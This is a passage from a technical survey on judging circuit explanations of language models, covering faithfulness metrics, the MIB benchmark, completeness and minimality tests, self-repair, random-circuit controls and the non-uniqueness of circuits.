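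The matched pairs give the strongest evidence against the IOI circuit, because its discoverers would have accepted this test. The circuit's mean error is low, but its worst error is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The ten worst matched pairs that the paper lists use sentences that look ordinary. In all ten, the model picks the right name and the circuit picks the giver, for example completing "Jacob gave a necklace to" with "Jacob".

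The high percentiles for IOI were particularly bad when the object was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They did not test this, and their data contained only eight objects, so it is hard to know how other objects would affect the results.

The Greater-than circuit did much better. As one would expect, it did worst when the clean prompt had a late year such as 1694, which allows few completions, and the corrupted prompt had a year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them. Even in the ten worst unmatched pairs, the circuit and the model had the same most likely token.

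The largest error in a sample depends on luck and on the size of the sample. A high percentile is easier to pin down. Suppose one wants an upper bound on the true $p$-th percentile $x_p$ of the divergence (with $p$ written as a fraction). Draw $n$ independent pairs, sort them, and take the value $\hat{x}_p$ at rank $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. This value fails as a bound only if at least that many draws fall below the true percentile, so

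$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\mathrm{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big)$$

where $F_{\mathrm{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. With a margin of half a percentage point, 1,049 independent pairs are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99.9th with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 points takes 31,236. A million pairs built from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts are not a million independent draws, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively count them as 1,000.

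### Scoring a discovery method over many circuit sizes

The scores described so far each judge one circuit of a fixed size. A discovery method usually gives every edge an importance score and lets the user choose a cutoff, and a cutoff that keeps many edges makes almost any method look faithful. Mueller and colleagues built their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods without fixing a cutoff. It uses GPT-2 small and three larger models, up to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA), and grade-school science questions in an easy and a harder set (ARC). Each prompt comes with a fixed corrupted counterpart, so everyone tests with the same replacement values.

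For each method, MIB builds circuits that contain 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, and computes the faithfulness $f$ of each. Plotted against the share of edges $k$, these values form a curve. The benchmark reports two areas, estimated with the trapezoidal rule:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. To put nodes and edges on one scale, each node in a circuit counts as all of its outgoing edges. If the circuit includes only some of the dimensions in a node's output, the node counts as the corresponding fraction of those edges.

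The two scores can rank methods differently when circuits overshoot. Suppose one method's curve sits at 0.9 for every size, giving a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. Another method's curve sits at 2 up to half of the edges and at 1 from there on, giving a better CPR of 1.5 but a worse CMD of 0.5. Curves like the second one arise when a method picks the edges that help the right answer and leaves out the ones that hurt it, such as those of the negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues regard both scores as legitimate, for different purposes. CPR suits finding the parts that promote a behaviour, and CMD suits explaining what the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer.

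If a curve never rises above 1, CPR and CMD add up to exactly 1. Otherwise, their sum exceeds 1 by twice the area between the curve and 1 where the curve is above 1. So a CPR above 1 always means that the curve rises above 1 somewhere, and if both scores are computed from the same circuits, CMD can't be smaller than CPR minus 1.

This makes some of the published numbers look impossible. On IOI with Gemma 2, one method has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04, where the CMD should be at least 2.2. The two scores come from different circuits, as Mueller and colleagues explain in the appendix to the benchmark paper. For CPR, they select the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD, the edges with the largest absolute scores, whether those edges help or hurt. That is reasonable, given the two purposes, but it means that a method's CPR and CMD shouldn't be read as two facts about one circuit.

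Most of the baselines in MIB are attribution methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching an edge without patching it. It multiplies the change in the sender's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the output measure at the receiver. The gradient can be misleading over such a large step, so EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The table gives the CMD of some methods on the public test sets; lower is better.

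| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | MCQA, Llama 3.1 | ARC (harder set), Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution by node | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

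Averaged across all tasks, EAP-IG did best on both CPR and CMD. Surprisingly, exact patching, which EAP only approximates, did badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, because it is slow. It also tests one edge at a time, and the effect of removing many edges together need not be the sum of their separate effects. Attribution by node did poorly because including a node means including many edges. Information flow routes, a method that finds similar vectors without intervening on the model, did worse than random edges in a few cases.

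Circuits found with mean ablation scored worse than circuits found with corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also tests with corrupted prompts. The compiled networks had likewise shown that circuits score better when the search method matches the test.

One should not read too much into a CMD of 0.01 or 0.03. The integral runs over the share of edges, so circuits with at most 1% of the edges account for only about 1% of it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at all up to that size and everything from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is already some 320 edges, which is more than anyone would want to interpret by hand. The score of 0.75 for random edges fits the same arithmetic. It is what results if random circuits recover nothing even with half of the edges, and the trapezoidal rule then draws a straight line up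 to the full model. (A low CMD is also no proof that the edges are the right ones. On networks whose mechanism is known, faithfulness can prefer the worse of two circuits.)

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models ran an open competition on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight circuit discovery methods. Averaging the edge scores of four existing methods gave the best CPR scores. On IOI with GPT-2 small, this average reached 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG. All three values are far above 1, so the higher score reflects more overshoot.

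Another team did best on CMD. They recomputed the edge scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped every edge whose score kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges that help produce the right answer. On IOI, this brought the CMD down to 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen, which had little room to improve. On MCQA with Llama, the same approach scored 0.45, three times as bad as EAP-IG. Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. The results are all labeled as coming from the private test set, but the rows for the older methods are identical to the public-test figures in the original benchmark paper.

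Several newer papers report MIB scores for their methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests an attribution method called RelP on Llama 3.1 and reports that it has the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) claims only that its method is comparable to EAP and EAP-IG on both scores.

CPR and CMD disagree most sharply in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which compares its method, JuntaLearner, with the published circuits of another method, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot. But the sum of $1 - \mathrm{CMD}$ over the twelve combinations is 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which makes their average CMDs about 0.24 and 0.92. Random edges had a CMD of around 0.7 in the original benchmark, so MAttr seems to reproduce the model's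 behaviour less closely than a random choice of edges would, although the comparison is loose because the circuits here consist of whole nodes.

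## Testing whether the circuit is necessary, complete and minimal

A circuit can reproduce the model's output without correctly describing how the model produces it. Faithfulness shows only that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour when everything else is ablated. The whole network passes that test perfectly, so a faithful circuit may contain parts that do nothing. It may also lack parts that the model uses, if the parts it includes can produce the behaviour on their own.

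For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a naive 13-head version that has no backup name movers, no negative name movers and fewer induction and duplicate token heads. The naive circuit's average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. A researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would have chosen the naive circuit and missed the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

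### Necessity

The opposite experiment is to ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. Here $F(C)$ is the circuit's average logit difference, written $m(C)$ in the faithfulness score, and $M \setminus C$ is the model without the circuit. The circuit is necessary for the behaviour if $F(M \setminus C)$ falls to $F(\varnothing)$, the level of the fully ablated model, and unnecessary if it stays near $F(M)$, the level of the full model.

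Passing this test is weak evidence on its own. In GPT-2 small, ablating only the first MLP block reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the model prefers John. A circuit consisting of only that block would therefore pass, even though an MLP block processes each position separately and can't detect which name occurs twice. The ablation presumably has this effect because many later components use the block's output, for this task and for others. Large circuits also pass more easily than small ones because ablating them does more damage. Measuring performance on an unrelated task under the same ablation helps, because a model's failure on the name task is little evidence about how it handles names if it fails at everything else too.

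Failing the test is harder to interpret, because of redundancy.

### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and gets the right answer if either works. Its logit difference is 3 with either head or both, and 0 with neither. A researcher finds A and proposes the circuit {A}.

The circuit is perfectly faithful, since $F(\{A\}) = F(M) = 3$. But removing A from the model leaves B in place, and the logit difference is still 3. Judged by this second test, A seems to contribute nothing, even though it is enough to produce the full logit difference.

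Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test for this kind of case (their own toy example has two whole circuits joined by an OR). It asks whether the circuit and the model still agree after both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. With $C = \{A\}$ and $K = \{A\}$, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 3. The incompleteness score is 3, as large as it can be here, and it reveals that something outside the circuit can do A's job. For the circuit {A, B}, the score is 0 whichever subset one removes.

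If $K$ is empty, the score is the faithfulness gap. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the score compares the model without the circuit to the fully ablated model, which is the necessity test. A complete circuit must therefore pass both tests and also agree with the model for every other subset $K$.

For minimality, each component $v$ should make a difference in at least one situation. Wang and colleagues look for a subset $K$ of the other components that makes

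$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

large. The $K$ is there because of redundancy too. In the circuit {A, B}, removing A alone changes nothing, and neither does removing B alone, so a test of single removals would call both of them superfluous. If $K = \{B\}$, removing A takes the logit difference from 3 to 0, and A counts as needed.

If components A and B can each produce the output without the other, a search that deletes any component whose removal leaves the output unchanged will delete whichever of the two it tries first and keep the other. The resulting circuit is faithful and minimal but includes only half of the mechanism.

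### How the IOI circuit scored

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues looked for bad ones in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random. They removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. And they built subsets greedily: starting from an empty $K$, they repeatedly sampled ten of the circuit's remaining heads and added the one that increased the incompleteness score most. They ran this search ten times and kept the five worst subsets that it had passed through. (The pseudocode in their appendix has a different rule, which adds the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own logit difference. Anyone repeating the test has to pick one.)

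The random subsets and the whole classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, which makes it hard to tell what the circuit is missing. One, for example, consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

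The naive circuit did visibly worse on the easier subsets, because the model kept performing after knockouts that ruined the circuit. This suggests that the extra 13 heads capture something real. But the greedy search found similarly large scores for both circuits, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs fails the hardest tests, so the published IOI circuit is more complete than the naive one but not complete by their own definition.

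The test covered only attention heads, leaving all MLP blocks intact in both the circuit and the model. Apart from the first, no MLP block seemed to matter much when ablated alone, but ablating all the later blocks together reduced the logit difference to −1.1.

In the minimality test, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of $K$. The table shows how much the change depends on $K$.

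| Head tested | Heads already removed | Logit difference before | After removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition head 8.10 | The other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Name mover 9.6 | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| Backup name mover 9.0 | Name movers and negative name movers | 0.45 | 0.41 |

(Head 8.10 is head 10 in layer 8, with both counts starting at 0.)

The S-inhibition head clearly belongs in the circuit. The backup head's effect is only just above 1%, a change of 0.04, even after a search for conditions in which it would matter. This small effect would be easier to interpret if we knew how heads outside the circuit score after the same kind of search. Oddly, removing the name mover makes the circuit better at the task. The formula takes the absolute value of the change, so a head counts as contributing whether it helps or harms performance.

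### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by knocking out all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching with those heads still knocked out, they found other heads writing the right name to the output, and labelled eight of them backup name movers using an admittedly arbitrary cutoff. Only four of the eight closely resemble the regular name movers. The negative name movers also pushed less against the right name, and one began to push towards it.

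Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors networks with backup parts. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without it. The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The more general term is self-repair.

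McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways on prompts about facts. The direct effect is how much a layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token when that output is converted straight into logits. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect ablating a layer to also disrupt the later layers that read from it. In the examples they show, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, and some MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less.

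To see what this does to an ablation score, suppose that a head adds 2 to the right logit. When someone ablates it, a backup head adds 1.2 more than before, and an MLP block subtracts 0.5 less. The logit falls by only $2 - 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.3$, and the head looks unimportant although it was doing most of the work. The backup head looks unimportant too, because ablating it alone leaves the original head in charge. Ablating one component at a time thus understates both. (The repair is usually partial. McGrath and colleagues still found that ablation lowered the logit on average.)

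Some of this apparent repair may not come from a backup system. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjacent layers partly cancel each other during ordinary runs in five of seven model families, and that a layer cancels less when the one before it writes less. In such a model, ablating a layer could appear to trigger a repair when the next layer just has less to cancel. This cancellation doesn't explain the IOI results, because GPT-2 does not show it.

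Self-repair affects faithfulness and necessity tests differently. A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, which prevents any backups there from compensating. A necessity test leaves those backups running. If a circuit passes the faithfulness test but fails the necessity test, that is a reason to look for backups before discarding the circuit. The obvious next step is to ablate the whole group of components and search the damaged model again, which is how the backup name movers were found. Comparing direct and total effects also helps, since a large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that something downstream is compensating.

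Whether backup parts should count as part of the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. If the claim is about how GPT-2 small picks Mary in an undisturbed run, heads that mostly act after a knockout matter little. If someone wants to switch the behaviour off, or predict what the model will do after an intervention, leaving those heads out gives the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition that includes backup parts, so a circuit may fail it and still describe ordinary runs reasonably well.

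### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

If a group of neurons is small enough, researchers can test every subset instead of a sample. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this for groups of 12 neurons, which have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets each. The study was motivated by a demonstration from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", whereas removing 18 random neurons did not. This shows that the group matters, but not how many of its neurons are needed or whether other neurons would have the same effect.

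The first study used ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Yavuz picked 12 neurons largely by their effect under zero ablation. Zeroing them all reduced the answer margin (the logit difference between the two options) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect. Zeroing the group also reduced the margin on rephrased questions, and by 24% on ten new ones. These results are good by the usual standards.

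Then Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The neurons output nearly the same values whatever the question. Zero ablation had removed a roughly constant signal that the answer depends on, but there was no evidence that this signal carried information about Paris. So the neurons are necessary in one sense, but these results don't support the claim that the model stores the capital of France in them. Resampling exposed this problem, which the random-neuron control could not detect.

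The second study used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", with three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step (Simba, in this example) over the answer to the full question (Scar). Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. Flipping the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped it had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common each flipped the answer.

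These two subsets behave in nearly the opposite way to redundant mechanisms like heads A and B. Overwriting either subset is enough to change the answer, whereas removing A or B alone changes nothing. A simpler reading is that the neurons' effects roughly add up, which fits Yavuz's data fairly well, and the answer flips once their total exceeds the margin. If each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine overlap.

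The results follow this pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the margin was below 4 but only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls this analysis exploratory. Whether a group of neurons looks unique therefore depends partly on how confident the model already was, so anyone who claims that some set of neurons is "the" cause of an answer should also report the margin.

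Yavuz works alone, the models are small, and no model had more than 11 two-step questions. The exhaustive search covered only subsets of 12 neurons selected mostly for their individual effects, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. A minimal subset of those 12 also may not be minimal in the whole model. I trust the warning about zero ablation more than the exact proportions, because one clear example is enough to support it.

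### Grades of minimality, and proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality, which can differ even when everyone agrees on which circuits are faithful enough. Their toy network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. It combines the components' outputs by exclusive or (XOR, written $\oplus$), so two identical values cancel. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The two matching pairs cancel and $v_6$ has no effect, so the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if it also always outputs $x_2$.

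| Grade | What a passing circuit must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component makes it fail | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component makes it fail | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it passes | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit anywhere has fewer components | $v_1$ |

(For the weakest grade, Hadad and colleagues give the first five components as the example and say that it meets no stricter grade. But removing any one of the five makes the circuit fail, so it is locally minimal as well.)

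Testing one removal at a time can miss a smaller circuit that works. In the locally minimal circuit, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which is sufficient by itself.

These grades conflict with completeness if a circuit passes by being faithful. In the model with heads A and B, {A} is minimal by all four definitions. The complete circuit {A, B} is not even quasi-minimal, because it stays faithful when either head is removed. Wang and colleagues' minimality test accepts {A, B}. Any claim that a circuit is minimal should therefore include the definition used. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will tend to discard backups.

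The grades also differ in how many tests it takes to reach them. For a network with $n$ components, a binary search takes about $\log n$ tests to find a quasi-minimal circuit. A locally minimal circuit can be found in at most about $n^2$ tests by going through the components repeatedly and deleting each one that the circuit can pass without. A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if the criterion is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. This is because a component that the search could not delete from a larger circuit can't be deleted from a smaller one either.

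Ordinary faithfulness is not monotonic, so adding heads to a circuit that passes can make it fail. The naive IOI circuit is part of the 26-head circuit but has a smaller error, and with a tolerance of 0.2 logits it would pass while the larger circuit would fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter criterion is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit's output must stay within a set tolerance of the model's for every input in a small region around a chosen input, and for every replacement value that inputs from a region at least as large can produce. One condition is that any mixture of activations from different inputs must also arise from some single input. This seems demanding for a network with several layers, where later activations depend on earlier ones.

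One way to certify a circuit is to use software that proves bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, instead of testing samples from it. In a trial on four image networks, only 10% to 47% of the circuits selected by testing samples and zeroing everything else, depending on the network, stayed within tolerance throughout the region. Circuits found with the software all did, by construction, and were only slightly larger, averaging 16 neurons instead of 13 for handwritten digits. The guarantee covers only tiny changes to the chosen images, and for the digits the circuit's logit for the right answer may still differ from the model's by up to 2.

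The proofs are also slow. Finding one certified circuit in the largest network took about 50 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for sampling. That network has 72 components at the level tested, and the smallest has 8. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and nobody has yet certified the IOI circuit this way. The experiment comparing grades of minimality used only the digit network, which has just over 30 neurons. In some runs, the single-pass search reached a proven lower bound on circuit size, so no smaller circuit could have passed.

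## Comparing the circuit with control circuits and repeated searches

A faithfulness score of 0.80 means little without the scores of other circuits of the same size on the same test. It also doesn't show whether the search would find the same circuit from a different set of prompts. Researchers therefore score control circuits, which they choose without looking for the behaviour, and repeat the search to see whether it finds the same circuit.

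### Random circuits of the same size

The simplest control is a random selection of as many edges or components as the candidate circuit has. One draws, say, 100 of these, ablates everything outside each, and scores them like the candidate. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a software library, CircuitKIT, that summarises the comparison as a z-score:

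$$z = \frac{y_{\mathrm{circuit}} - \bar{y}_{\mathrm{rand}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

Here $y_{\mathrm{circuit}}$ is the circuit's score, and $\bar{y}_{\mathrm{rand}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{rand}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random circuits' scores. If the circuit scores 0.80 and the random circuits average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, then $z = 0.75/0.03 = 25$.

A z-score of 25 is less decisive than it sounds, because the standard deviation is tiny when nearly all random circuits score close to zero. A circuit that recovers only a fifth of the behaviour (a score of 0.20) still gets $z = 5$. It is also unsafe to convert z into a probability using a normal distribution, since most random circuits may recover nothing while an occasional one contains the crucial part. It is safer to count how many random circuits the candidate beats. If it beats all 100, the chance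 of that happening to a circuit drawn in the same way is 1 in 101.

CircuitKIT also divides the circuit's score by the random average, which gives 16 in the example. If the random average is zero or negative, the ratio is meaningless and the library shows a flag instead. For IOI circuits that EAP-IG found in six models, the ratio ranged from 1.2 in Gemma 2 to 7.2 in Llama 3.2, excluding one flagged model. The Gemma circuit had a perfect faithfulness of 1.00 when corrupted activations replaced everything outside it. A reader who saw only that number would not know that a random circuit came close on the baseline test.

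The comparison also depends on how the random circuits are drawn. An edge can pass on information about the prompt only if that information has reached the node the edge starts from. A random set of 3% of a network's edges contains all of any particular three-edge route only about once in 37,000 draws, so most edges in the set carry no information about the prompt, and such sets are easy to beat. A random circuit built from complete paths between input and output is a harder control.

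Another control takes the components with the largest weights, again matched in number. This selection ignores the task, but components with large weights may well affect the output on any task. A circuit that beats random selections and only ties with this one might just consist of generally influential parts. CircuitKIT includes both controls. (Researchers can also randomise the model's weights or use a nonsense task, which matters most when they compare models.)

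### Formal tests against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these comparisons into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it only if the data would be very improbable if it were true (here, a probability below 5%). They tested six circuits: those in the two compiled networks, the IOI, Greater-than and Docstring circuits, and an induction circuit from a small two-layer transformer.

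Two of the tests use random circuits built from complete paths. The sufficiency test checks whether the candidate is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The null hypothesis is that it is not, and with 100 random circuits, the candidate must beat at least 96 to reject it, because it could beat 95 by luck. The random circuits may be larger than the candidate, which makes the test harder to pass. The IOI and Greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, while the induction and Docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%.

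A random circuit with 90% of the edges can easily lack one that the behaviour needs, so it is not very surprising when a candidate circuit beats it. If a behaviour needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, the circuit keeps all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore predict that, if the candidate is the mechanism, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as it contains the whole candidate. This prediction roughly held, and it held better for the induction circuit than for Docstring.

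For partial necessity, the null hypothesis is that ablating the candidate does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the Docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model. Oddly, for IOI and Greater-than, replacing the entire model's activations with corrupted ones did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit can't by itself establish the circuit's quality.

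Their other three tests are much stricter, and here a circuit passes if the data do not reject the null hypothesis.

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit does better at the task than the full model with a probability between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full model's score on it.
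- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit changes its score more than removing an unneeded edge does, at least 90% of the time. To find out what an unneeded edge does, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, delete one of the new edges, and repeat this up to 10,000 times.

| Test | Compiled | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
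| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | unclear |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from the rest of the model | – | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from the whole model | – | pass | pass | pass | fail |

(The caption of the published table for the strict tests describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but the text treats it as a pass. For Docstring's minimality, the main text reports a pass, whereas the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random ones.)

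The IOI and induction circuits clearly failed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the induction circuit outperformed its model on 3%. But the test counts how often a circuit outperforms the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that always falls 0.01 logits short fails, while one that is off by 3 logits in alternating directions passes. A circuit can also fail the independence test for an uninteresting reason, such as the full model and the remainder both performing better on prompts with common names.

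The minimality test is the most useful of the three because it supplies the comparison that Wang and colleagues' 1% threshold lacked. It also showed that about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the Greater-than circuit could be removed with little change in faithfulness.

A circuit passes the strict tests when they detect no problem, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The induction circuit, which did best, had a dataset of only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

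### Running the search again

A circuit can beat every control and still be one of many that would have done so. To check, one repeats the search with a new random seed or a new sample of prompts and measures how much the two circuits overlap. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of edges or components that both circuits contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

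$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common have a similarity of $60/140 = 0.43$. This measure also needs a baseline, because two random circuits that each contain a share $p$ of the network's edges have a similarity of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.015 for 3% of the edges and 0.54 for 70%.

Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG with three seeds on two tasks in each of their six models. The average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.92, higher than even random circuits with 70% of the components would reach. These circuits consist of whole heads and MLP blocks, though, and two searches can find the same components but different edges between them.

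Changing the discovery method had a larger effect. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues checked how many of 15 heads from the published circuit appeared among each method's 15 top-ranked components. EAP-IG's list contained nine, and the list from Hsu and colleagues' contextual decomposition method contained none. But the contextual decomposition circuit still scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two versions of faithfulness. Part of the disagreement arises because the published circuit has only attention heads, while 12 of the 15 components on the contextual decomposition list were MLP blocks, which could not have matched.

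Paraphrased prompts allow two checks. The first, used by CircuitKIT, keeps the circuit, scores it again on reworded prompts or on prompts with an irrelevant sentence added, and divides the new score by the old one. A ratio near 1 means that the circuit still works. The second repeats the search on the reworded prompts, which may return a different circuit even if the old one still works on them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which different IOI sentence templates led to systematically different circuits within the same model.

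### Counting every circuit in a small network

Repeated searches only sample the possible circuits, but in a tiny network one can list them all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two inputs. It then ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them made no errors.

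They also searched for interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron in a way that fits the neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 0.7. Nothing in the activations favours either cutoff, so both interpretations are valid if the later neurons can also be given gates that fit. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

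As the width of the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations across circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, among networks that had any. No network had exactly one interpretation. Searching the network for a place that implements a proposed algorithm did not produce a unique answer either, and in the XOR network two different algorithms both fitted perfectly. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates.

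These counts exaggerate the number of different mechanisms, because a working circuit and the same circuit with a useless edge added count as two. The test is also coarse, because a logic gate with two inputs has only four cases to get right. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject a quite different explanation just because it has one more node.

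In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, a search of just the last few layers found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, later work by the same group found that gradient-based attribution scores, such as those from EAP-IG, vary widely from input to input. This variation is compatible with the high overlap in the CircuitKIT results, because those results average over many prompts and compare components rather than edges.

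### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for this problem beyond networks with a handful of neurons, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth, ten others, and then the first five again. The model's task is to copy the sixth word next.

The rule is the same for rare and common words, so the researchers varied only word frequency. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data, with the same distribution of word lengths in each band, and added a control condition that sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five models in each of the five conditions, drawing new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

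By the usual standards, these are good circuits. Each one outperformed all 100 random edge sets of the same size, but this was the easy test described above, because the researchers did not require the random edges to connect. Ablating the circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

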